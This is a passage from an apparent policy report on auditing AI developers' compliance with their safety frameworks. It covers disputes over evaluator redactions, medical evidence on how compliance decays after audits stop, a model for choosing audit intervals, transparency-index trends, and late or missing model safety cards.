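| Auditor identity | Names and backgrounds; no fees that depend on the result; no other business with Norland |
| Scope | Ten criteria from the framework in force on 3 November; no judgement on whether the tests were good ones |
| Methodology | Two auditors marked every criterion separately; how often they disagreed; scoring rules fixed in advance |
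| Access | Three weeks on site; searched the test system directly; Norland refused two interviews |
| Integrity of the process | Norland saw the draft for ten working days; one mark changed, after it produced a missing log |
| Review | An outside expert read the full report; how to challenge a finding |

The scope and access entries should also record what the auditors wanted and did not get. For example, Mother Jones noticed that OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Without the footnote, readers of METR's eventual report could have assumed that METR chose the scope.

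The card gives only context, so a compliance report still needs the findings. The auditors should print all ten marks with a sentence of evidence for each, Norland's reply beside every finding it disputes, and the corrective-action log with its three rates. The report should open with two or three plain paragraphs, because a journalist or a pension fund will read little else.

Some evidence will have to stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, notes where non-public evidence informed METR's conclusions. A compliance report could likewise list, for each mark, the important evidence that the auditors can and cannot discuss. If Norland's bills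 for computing time are confidential, the report can say that the auditors used them to confirm the number of attempts and that the mark depends on them.

The contract should set the publication date. If the date depends on Norland finishing its corrections, Norland can delay bad news by delaying the work. If the auditors find a security weakness that attackers could use, they can hold back the details until Norland has fixed it, but still report on the due date that the weakness exists. Findings about dates, versions and sign-offs would not help attackers.

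### The dispute over who controls publication

The September promises of editorial independence did not settle what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported on 13 October, in a story carried by the Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

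Both companies objected to the description. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it asked only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are ordinary in commercial contracts, but their effect depends on what the company may call confidential.

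Two days later Anthropic announced its access agreement with METR, which does not let Anthropic veto METR's findings. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic must still approve SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.

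METR wrote its November report under a separate arrangement that began before the September pledges and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its conclusions were a judgement call, and readers lacked the evidence they needed to judge for themselves.

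Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give other developers a roadmap, making the risks that worried METR worse.

The roadmap argument is serious, because an evaluator who warns that AI development is going too fast should not publish instructions for going faster. But the same argument applies to almost anything a competitor would like to know, and the company with the commercial interest decides when to use it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in exchange for privileged access. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which more than 200 researchers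 had signed by mid-October, asks for protection from retaliation as well as control over findings.

An investor's opinion column in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the public version still record the evaluator's conclusion and the reasons for any redaction. Both sides would need to trust the reviewer, perhaps a government institute, with the secrets. The review would take time, and a company might object to letting another outsider read the material, but this is still better than letting the company judge its own redactions.

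Governments have not provided a rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September, lists independent evaluation among its four measures but does not say how to do it, which makes the commitment easy to keep. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements as honouring the accord and did not mention Sam Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access.

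Compliance audits should cause fewer disputes over redaction, because they need little secret material. The contract could therefore bar the developer from redacting any criterion, any mark or the existence of any finding. The developer could redact only supporting details, and the reviewer would settle any disagreements.

Developers can influence a report even when rules limit redactions. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions was lost beyond the disclosed redactions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. This suggests that evaluators soften reports without anyone ordering them to. Fixed criteria help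 because an auditor who has agreed in advance what "not met" means has less room to soften a finding.

### Gaming and selective disclosure

A company can improve its published results without improving its safety. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations, surgeons and hospitals shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. A developer could be similarly selective about which releases are audited. If the audit covers only "major" models, Norland could avoid it by calling a risky model a preview or an update. The published report should therefore list every release in the period and identify which ones the auditors examined.

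The evidence from ambulance services is more mixed. The countries of the United Kingdom had similar targets for reaching life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but only England published star ratings of its services and put the jobs of failing services' managers at risk. Bevan and Hamblin's *Hitting and Missing Targets by Ambulance Services for Emergency Calls* (2009) reports a large improvement in England that the other countries did not match, but also signs that some services had altered their recorded times to meet the target. Auditors can expect similar gaming of Norland's two-week outside attack, which might last exactly 14 days with only one tester working on most of them, so they should collect hours worked as well as dates.

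Selective disclosure is harder to catch because every published sentence can be true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on METR's November report, describes one example. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

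A list of redactions would not have caught this, because nobody blacked anything out. It would also have missed the evidence left out of the earlier risk report that METR reviewed. METR found no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked for comment, yet the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. For every number or claim about testing in a system card, compliance auditors could also check whether the private record supports it and whether a reader who saw that record would come away with a different impression.

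A developer can also suppress a whole audit, and outsiders may not notice if nobody announced it. DeVito and colleagues could count missing trial results only because sponsors had to register their trials in advance. Auditors should therefore post a notice on the day they sign the contract, stating the release they will examine, the criteria and the publication date. If no report appears by that date, outsiders will know that it is missing and whom to ask.

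## Following up: what happens to compliance when auditing stops

A published audit covers past releases, and by the time anyone reads it the developer is preparing the next one. Auditors have to decide when to come back, which depends on how long corrections last when nobody is checking. Ivers and Foy say this question needs much more study even in medicine, and nobody has measured it for AI developers. Medical researchers have followed several groups of doctors after feedback or payments ended. Most groups lost part of their improvement, and some lost all of it.

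### Antibiotic prescribing after feedback ended

The starkest loss of compliance came in a trial that Jeffrey Gerber and colleagues ran at 18 paediatric practices, described in *Optimal Antibiotic Use Wanes Without Clinician Feedback* from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The trial aimed to cut the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria, where a narrower drug would do. Nine practices received education, prescribing audits and feedback, and the other nine received nothing. All 18 used the same electronic health record, according to the abstract of the 2013 trial, *Effect of an Outpatient Antimicrobial Stewardship Intervention on Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Prescribing*.

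Broad-spectrum prescribing fell from 26.8% to 14.3% in the practices with feedback, and from 28.4% to 22.6% in the others. Eighteen months after the researchers stopped the feedback, the rates had risen to 27.9% and 30.2%, respectively.

Prescribing got worse in both groups, so something besides the end of feedback was pushing it up, and the difference between the groups is more informative. The practices with feedback started 1.6 points below the others, were 8.3 points below when feedback ended, and were 2.3 points below 18 months later. Adjusted for the initial difference, the benefit shrank from 6.7 points to 0.7.

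Jeffrey Linder and colleagues got a more mixed result with adult patients. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes their trial of 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, which tested three ways of discouraging antibiotics for infections they don't help. The first was a suggestion of other treatments in the patient record, and the second was a prompt there to justify the prescription in writing. The third, a form of audit and feedback, was a monthly email comparing the clinician's prescribing rate with those of the best performers. After 18 months the researchers ended all three and followed prescribing for another year, over 7,489 visits.

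| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing when it ended | A year later | Points below the control group, then and a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8, then 3.0 |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1, then 1.6 |
| Comparison with top performers | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4, then 5.5 |

Only the group that had received comparisons was still significantly better than the control group after a year, in a model that adjusted for differences between practices and clinicians. Even that group's advantage had shrunk, partly because the control group kept improving. The clinicians were volunteers, and one year is a short follow-up. Linder suggested in Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) that clinics might keep the interventions permanently, since they cost little.

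Later studies mostly fall between these two. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed American primary care for 14 months after monthly peer comparisons ended. The prescribing rate was 35.2% before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% afterwards, so about half the gain was lost. *Targeting Overtreatment of Asymptomatic Bacteriuria in the Emergency Department* found a partial rebound within three months of stopping audit and feedback in a Barcelona emergency department. Neither study had a randomised control group to show what would have happened anyway.

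The best result comes from rural China, where *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* found that the gains were well maintained 12 months after the researchers left. But the follow-up covered only one county of the original trial, and the researchers expected a decline without further support.

### What happened when payments stopped

Studies of financial incentives are larger and run for longer. Payment is a stronger and cruder tool than feedback, but withdrawing either one means that an outsider stops attaching consequences to a measure that people have got used to meeting.

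Lester and colleagues, in *The Impact of Removing Financial Incentives from Clinical Quality Indicators* (2010), followed four measures from 1999 to 2007 at 35 clinics of Kaiser Permanente, an American organisation that both insures and treats its members. The study covered about 2.5 million adults, according to the review *Characterization and effectiveness of pay-for-performance in ophthalmology*. Screening of diabetic patients for eye disease rose from 84.9% to 88.1% during five years of bonuses. Over the next four years, without bonuses, it fell every year, ending at 80.5%, below its starting level. Cervical cancer screening also fell after its bonus ended, and started to recover when Kaiser brought the bonus back.

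In Britain, the Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid general practices since 2004 for meeting many indicators. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, compared 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 with six that kept them, using records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Performance on all 12 fell in the first year, while performance on the six hardly changed. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had lifestyle advice recorded fell by 62.3 percentage points. Thyroid testing, where the laboratory result enters the record automatically, fell by 12.1 points. The Jersey Evening Post reported a 9.2% fall in thyroid testing after three years, so the decline had not continued.

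A doctor who stops ticking a box may still be giving the advice, so some of the 62-point drop probably reflects advice that was given but not recorded. A missing blood test, however, means the test was not done. Auditors of an AI developer would have the same trouble telling skipped work from unrecorded work if they relied on forms that staff fill in, and much less trouble if they relied on logs that the test software writes automatically.

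Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared the two countries on 16 indicators. Scotland had fallen behind on 12 after one year and on 10 after three. Recording of care plans for people with serious mental illness was 31 percentage points lower than in England after one year and 40 points lower after three. Flu vaccination rates for people with heart disease or diabetes did not differ significantly.

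Scotland also kept collecting national data on these indicators after the payments stopped, so measurement alone did not keep practice from declining. The same could happen in any AI audit scheme that continues to score developers against criteria but lets the feedback, deadlines and publication lapse.

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) combined the British studies in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*. Across 31 indicators, recorded quality was a median of 10.7 points below the earlier trend one year after payments ended, and 12.8 points below after three. Introducing payments had brought a median gain of 6.1 points at one year and only 0.7 at three, so practices generally lost at least as much as the scheme had added. The reviewers found no link between an indicator's level in the year before payments ended and how far it fell.

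Some withdrawals of payment did no visible harm. Morales and colleagues describe a study that found no decline by 2012 in eight indicators that carried payments only from 2004 to 2006. But practices still earned money indirectly from seven of the eight. For example, they no longer got paid for measuring blood pressure but still got paid for controlling it, which they could not show without measuring it.

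The losses also seem reversible. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found that checks on weight, cholesterol and alcohol use fell immediately when the British scheme dropped them and rose again when it restored them.

### Why some gains lasted longer

CIDRAP reports two explanations from Linder's team for why the effect of peer comparison lasted. The other interventions depended on prompts in the patient record, and clinicians may have noticed quickly when the prompts disappeared. Comparison with the best performers may also have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Debra Goff, an outside pharmacist quoted in the same article, attributed the lasting effect to competitiveness and to people complying when they know someone is watching. Her second point fits the other two groups better, since the watching ended for every group.

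Neither explanation accounts for Gerber's result, because his paediatricians went back to their old habits even though they had received feedback and had not relied on prompts. Evidently some audit and feedback programmes have lasting effects and others don't. In the 14-month American follow-up, the researchers credited the simplicity of their programme, which gave doctors two easily understood figures every month.

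The gains have held up better where the check became part of somebody's normal work. In the Chinese trial described by Ivers and Foy, hospitals reviewed prescribing at their existing monthly administrative meetings, and the heaviest prescribers had to explain their decisions. *The long-term sustainability of a respiratory culture nudge* reports on a prompt that a hospital built into its laboratory results and never removed. Three years later, the prompt was still associated with less use of broad-spectrum drugs. By contrast, *Is Education Alone Enough to Sustain Improvements of Antimicrobial Stewardship* found that the effect of a single one-hour education session for Australian doctors had declined after a year.

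The kind of task also makes a large difference. Ho and colleagues separated simple steps, which a doctor can do in any consultation, from complex ones such as diabetic foot screening, which usually need their own appointment. Three years after payments ended, the simple steps were a median of 18 points below trend and the complex ones 46 points below. Treatments, such as vaccination, were only about 3 points below.

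Most of the steps a safety framework promises are more like foot screening than a blood pressure reading, because somebody has to book an outside team for two weeks, reserve computing time and hold the launch date. If the pattern carries over, developers would drop these steps first when auditing stops, and would keep signing and dating forms the longest. This is a guess from a distant field, but auditors can test it with little effort by checking the most demanding criteria first.

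### A simple model of decay

To choose an interval between audits, it helps to write down what decay might look like. The simplest assumption is that compliance slides back towards an old level, quickly at first and then more slowly:

C(t) = C0 + (C1 − C0) × e^(−λt)

- C(t) is compliance t months after the last audit, as a percentage of criteria met.
- C1 is compliance just after that audit, once the developer has made its corrections.
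- C0 is the baseline to which compliance would eventually return if nobody audited again.
- λ (lambda) is the rate of decay per month. It equals ln 2 divided by the half-life, which is the time in which half of the remaining gain disappears. The symbol ln means the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

Suppose the auditors set a floor, Cmin, below which they do not want compliance to fall. Putting Cmin in place of C(t) and solving for time gives the longest safe gap between audits, T:

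T = ln[(C1 − C0) / (Cmin − C0)] / λ

The formula works only if the floor lies between C0 and C1. If the baseline is already above the floor, compliance never reaches it.

If a developer's compliance is 90% after an audit, with a baseline of 50%, a floor of 80% and a half-life of six months, then λ is 0.693 / 6, or about 0.116 per month. The gain above baseline is 40 points, of which 30 must remain, so T is ln(40/30) / 0.116, or about 2.5 months. These inputs are all invented. Nobody has measured a baseline or a half-life for any AI developer.

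The answer is sensitive to each guess. With a half-life of 12 months, T doubles to five months. Either raising the baseline from 50% to 70% or lowering the floor from 80% to 70% makes T six months. The safe gap can be much shorter than the half-life because, under the original guesses, the developer can lose only a quarter of its gain before reaching the 80% floor.

Six months is not unreasonable by medical standards. If the benefit in Gerber's trial decayed smoothly from 6.7 points to 0.7 over 18 months, its half-life was about five and a half months. But this estimate uses only two measurements, and the second is so close to zero that a small error in it would change the result a lot. Ho and colleagues report median losses of 10.7 points at one year and 12.8 at three, which would fit a half-life of just under five months. These losses would fit a sudden drop in the first few weeks equally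 well, since most of the British data are annual.

A sudden drop would be evidence against the model. If staff stop doing a step as soon as they learn that nobody will check it, no interval between audits is short enough, and compliance depends on whether they expect another audit. Kaiser's eye screening rate contradicted the model in another way, by ending up below its starting level.

A single developer's compliance will not follow a smooth curve. With ten criteria, it moves in jumps of ten points, so a developer at 90% reaches the 80% floor by missing one more criterion. The auditors should use the model to discuss how long to wait between audits, not to forecast compliance.

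### Calendar audits or an audit at every release

Auditors could return on fixed dates or whenever the developer releases a model. For medicine, Ivers and Foy advise setting the frequency of feedback by the number of new cases, and in a compliance audit each release is a case.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and six more models or pairs of models by 5 February 2026. Based on the dates in its announcements, the table shows how many days would have passed between the latest audit and each launch. The yearly audit is on 1 March 2025. The half-yearly schedule adds an audit on 1 September, and the quarterly schedule adds two more, on 1 June and 1 December. The last column assumes an audit on the day of each release, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

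| Release | Date | Yearly | Half-yearly | Quarterly | At each release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 157 | 157 | 65 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 212 | 28 | 28 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 228 | 44 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 268 | 84 | 84 | 40 |
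| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 341 | 157 | 66 | 73 |
| Launches within 76 days of an audit | | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The 76 days are the 2.5 months from the invented example, so the bottom row compares the schedules but does not measure Anthropic's actual compliance. A yearly audit, the interval Illinois has chosen, would not have fallen close enough before any of the six launches. Quarterly audits do nearly as well as an audit at every release, with four visits instead of six.

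Another advantage of release-triggered audits is that the records are fresh and the people who made the decisions still remember why. Ivers, Sales and colleagues (2014), in *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions*, suggest that recipients are more likely to accept data as relevant and accurate when it arrives soon after the work it describes. They also note that how often to give feedback was still an open question.

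But releases can come too close together for an audit to finish between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out 16 days after Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit with a few weeks on site and ten working days for the developer to correct errors would have taken longer than that, so the second launch would have gone ahead before anyone had agreed on the findings from the first audit. The developer also decides what counts as a release, and therefore what triggers an audit. A calendar audit covers the models the developer leaves out, along with any tests that the framework requires between releases.

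A mixture of short checks and full audits seems best. At every release, one auditor would check the criteria that depend on dates and automatic records, such as when the tests finished, whether the tested file matches the released one, whether an executive signed and when the system card came out. This should take a few days. Twice a year, a full team would assess all the criteria for every release since its last visit, including those that take longer to judge, such as how hard the outside team tried. The full audit would happen sooner if a release failed the short check. It would also happen sooner if a release crossed a risk threshold for the first time, because the developer would then be using safeguards it had never had to apply before.

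### Surprise checks

Auditors may worry that a developer will tidy up before an announced visit. Two useful tests of this in hospitals had conflicting results.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) reports a trial that randomised 23 Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. Inspectors checked 113 indicators and found no significant difference in compliance between the two groups, so the announced hospitals had apparently gained little from the warning. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff worked differently while inspectors were present and then went back to normal.

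Advance notice matters less in a compliance audit than in a hospital visit, because the auditors are reading records of tests that have already happened. A developer with a month's notice cannot go back and run ten attempts per task before a launch that took place in May. It could only forge the logs, and auditors who search the test system themselves might notice. Unannounced visits would also be difficult at a company that screens each visitor and supplies the equipment.

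Keeping the choice of release secret would be more useful. After each launch, the auditors could decide at random whether that release gets the full audit. The developer would then have to run every test on every model, since any of them might be audited. The contract should specify who makes the random selection and how, so that a developer with a bad result cannot claim that the auditors singled it out.

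### Auditing less often

A developer that passes several audits will ask for fewer, and never agreeing would be expensive and would remove one reason to do well. Harold Dodge's *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943) gave factories a rule for reducing inspections. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row are free of defects. They then check only a random fraction, and go back to checking every item as soon as they find a defect.

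The same rule could work for releases, with two cautions. First, a clean run proves little when a developer has so few releases. A developer that meets a particular criterion on only 80% of its releases still has a 41% chance of meeting it four times in a row. Second, the British evidence does not support trusting a good record, since practices that did well before the payments ended declined about as much as the rest.

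Auditors should reduce the frequency of full audits but never announce an end to them. After, say, four clean releases, they could do the full audit on a random half of launches and keep the short check of dates and records on all of them. If the developer then skipped a step on three launches in a row, the full audit would have a one in eight chance of missing all three. One failure on a serious criterion would restore the full schedule.

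Dropping criteria from the audit is riskier than making fewer visits. Ivers and Foy note that removing an indicator may signal that the work behind it no longer matters. If the auditors want a shorter list, they can rotate the criteria and tell the developer that any of them may return at the next audit.

### The cost of audit fatigue

Repeated audits can also wear people out. Ivers and Foy warn that giving professionals an ever-growing list of tasks may not be sustainable, and that feedback can worsen burnout or make people disengage if they see it as a threat to their identity.

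At an AI developer, the burden would fall on a small group. Six full audits a year, each with three weeks on site, would mean 18 weeks of auditors questioning the same people who have to prepare the next model's tests. An audit that takes an engineer away from testing for a week could reduce safety even as the score rises. Something similar may have happened in British general practice. Three years after the payment scheme began, care it had never covered was a median of 1.9 points below its earlier trend, although Ho and colleagues based this on only one study.

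The short check at each release would take little staff time, because the auditor can pull most of the evidence from the test system without asking anyone. But Ivers and Foy point out that automatically collected data can miss the detail that makes professionals believe the results, so the developer should get its correction period for these checks too.

Fatigue should also be visible in the corrective-action log. If Norland's written replies get shorter, arrive later or repeat the wording of the previous round, the staff are probably answering the auditors without acting on the findings. Another audit would then make things worse. The auditors would do better to cut the list of criteria to the few that do most to prevent harm.

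## Judging whether developers' compliance has declined

People who say that AI developers keep their promises less well than before rely on public documents. Those documents clearly show that several companies now promise less. They are much weaker evidence that companies keep their promises less well, because the best repeated measurement changed its method and nobody has counted both the on-time and the late safety reports.

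### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since October 2023. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers score each company on its main model, giving one point for each of 100 indicators if the company has published the relevant information.

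| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Developers that agreed to write a report | Not asked | 14 of 19 (74%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the progress of 2024 has reversed. That edition was still the latest in October 2026. A Brazilian report on it, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), advises readers to interpret the fall from 58 to 40 points with care because the criteria changed.

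Only 14 of the 100 indicators in the index's 2025 edition concern a model's abilities, its risks and the measures against them. Another 16 concern other aspects of the model itself, 34 concern what goes into it, including training data, computing power and water use, and 36 concern how people use it and what happens afterwards. The indicator closest to a compliance audit is whether a developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release. Four of the 13 companies met it: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

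A company can therefore lose points without breaking a safety promise, for example by no longer publishing its carbon emissions. A broken promise can also leave the score unchanged, because the researchers score only one model per company. They scored OpenAI on o3, so a missing report for any other OpenAI model did not affect its score.

### Taking the 17-point fall apart

The published scores are enough for a rough calculation of how much of the fall comes from the change of companies.

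| Group | Mean score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine of them that the researchers scored again, in 2024 | About 55 | −3 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 | −6 |
| All 13 in 2025, including four new ones | 41 | −8 |

About half of the fall in the average score comes from adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 21.5. Another three points come from the departure of five developers that had scored above average. Lower scores among the companies assessed in both years account for only about a third of the fall.

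Even that third reflects changes in scoring as well as behaviour. The researchers made several indicators stricter. A company used to earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier, because a company can now earn the point by naming the supplier that holds the missing information. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect.

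A change in how the information was collected also affects the comparison between years. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own reports. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers compiled their reports from public documents. Reports written by the researchers scored about half as much as those written by companies. Mistral's score had the largest drop, from 55 to 18, partly because it did not write its own report and partly because the model scored in 2024 had open weights and the one scored in 2025 was closed. Among the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the mean fell by only one or two points, but some individual scores changed much more. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while OpenAI fell by 14 and Meta by 29.

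Companies can also raise their scores by disputing them. After the first round of scoring in 2025, the researchers sent every company its results and invited corrections. The replies raised the average score by 9.7 points, more than the drop among the nine repeat companies.

Some declines in disclosure don't depend on the scoring method. AI21 Labs published the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power. It also described at some length how it enforces its usage policies for GPT-4, but offered little more than a sentence on this for o3. The cleanest test would be to compare the nine companies' total scores on the nine unchanged indicators, a total of 81 marks in each year.

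The fall in participation is harder to explain away, although the pool of companies changed here as well. All nine repeat companies reported in 2024, but seven agreed to report in 2025, and none of the newly approached companies agreed. Anthropic, one of the two that dropped out, still discussed its scores with the researchers at length. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

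Participation matters because writing a report leads companies to publish more. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of that year's rise. If fewer companies write reports, the public loses some of this information, even if the companies have not become more secretive.

A longer comparison is less gloomy. The average score of the six companies scored in all three years rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, despite the stricter indicators. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google scored higher, while Meta and OpenAI scored lower and went from being the two most open of the six to the two least open. Because the companies have moved apart, a single average describes the change poorly.

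### Late and missing safety reports since 2025

System cards are closer to what a compliance auditor would check. In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and published its system card weeks later. Google's similar delay a few weeks after that drew far more attention.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list the promises this appeared to break. Google had agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art, including safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. It made similar promises under a G7 code later that year and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

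On 2 April a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A six-page card followed about three weeks after the launch. In May Google said that a fuller technical report would come with the final version, since the model on offer was a "preview", and a longer report appeared in late June. This account comes from Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, which the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) published on 29 August. The signatories, who according to TIME came from several parties and included a former defence secretary, objected to the delay, the thin card and Google's refusal to say whether government institutes had tested the model.

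Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Whether it kept them depends on when deployment starts. The model card was three weeks late if deployment starts when the public can use a model, the definition requested in the letter, but early if it starts with the final version. Google had not answered when asked about the outside testing in April, and it still did not say whether the institute had finished before the launch.

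Meta released Llama 4 in April with a model card about as brief as Google's. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for it.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. AllSides (2025), excerpting TechCrunch's story, quotes a spokesperson saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. The White House promise covers only releases more powerful than the state of the art, which gives the argument some support. But "frontier" is a relative term, and a company with one very strong model could use it to exempt almost everything else it sells.

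In July xAI released Grok 4 without a card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether one existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but gave no results. His explanation is the least useful to an outsider of any in this record, because it means that results exist but remain unpublished.

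A less publicized dispute concerns OpenAI's "Pro" models. They use the same underlying model as the standard versions but apply more computing power to each answer by making several attempts in parallel. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing system card for o3. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, objected that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so.

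OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, says the company treated results for the standard reasoning version as "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat most of the tests. It did test the Pro version on biology, because the model was already near the "High" threshold there and extra computing power can raise scores. This procedure was reasonable, and OpenAI justified it in writing. But OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without cards of their own, and the GPT-5.4 card covers only the standard reasoning version. The August reasoning may still apply, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI tested the later Pro versions separately on biology.

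### Decay, weakened commitments and disputes over scope

Auditors should count a case as a decline in compliance only if the developer once did better on the same criterion, although critics often describe all these cases as backsliding. xAI's case does not qualify, because the company had published no safety results for earlier Grok models either. OpenAI's is a better candidate, since it normally published a card with each model, but its explanation makes the GPT-4.1 case a dispute about which models the promise covers.

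| Case | Best description | Criterion that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | Late report | The card comes out on the day customers get access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late report, with a dispute over "preview" | The clock starts at first public access |
| GPT-4.1 | Dispute over scope | The framework names the models it exempts, before launch |
| Grok 4 | Missing report, unexplained | The card comes out on the day customers get access |
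| "Pro" models | Dispute over scope | The card covers every setting on sale, or gives a reason for relying on another's results |
| Pledges to pause | Weakened commitment | Auditors also mark the release against the earlier text |

The record has other limits. Nearly all of it concerns reporting, which is only one of the four parts of compliance. Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and if so, its evaluation procedure may have gone well even though its publishing did not. The record also includes only cases that journalists and campaigners noticed. Reporters who had written about a missing card in March were more likely to look for the next one, and cards published on time don't make news. Known breaches also tend to increase as companies make more promises. For example, xAI could breach its limit on dishonesty only after it had published a numerical limit.

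### The retreat from pledges to pause

The evidence that commitments have weakened is firmer, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the AI Safety Index's panel accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" when they loosened their pause pledges. Axios adds that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. That is a reason to be sceptical of how the panel describes the changes, though the changes in wording are documented.

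The clearest example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, to avoid slowing its development, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

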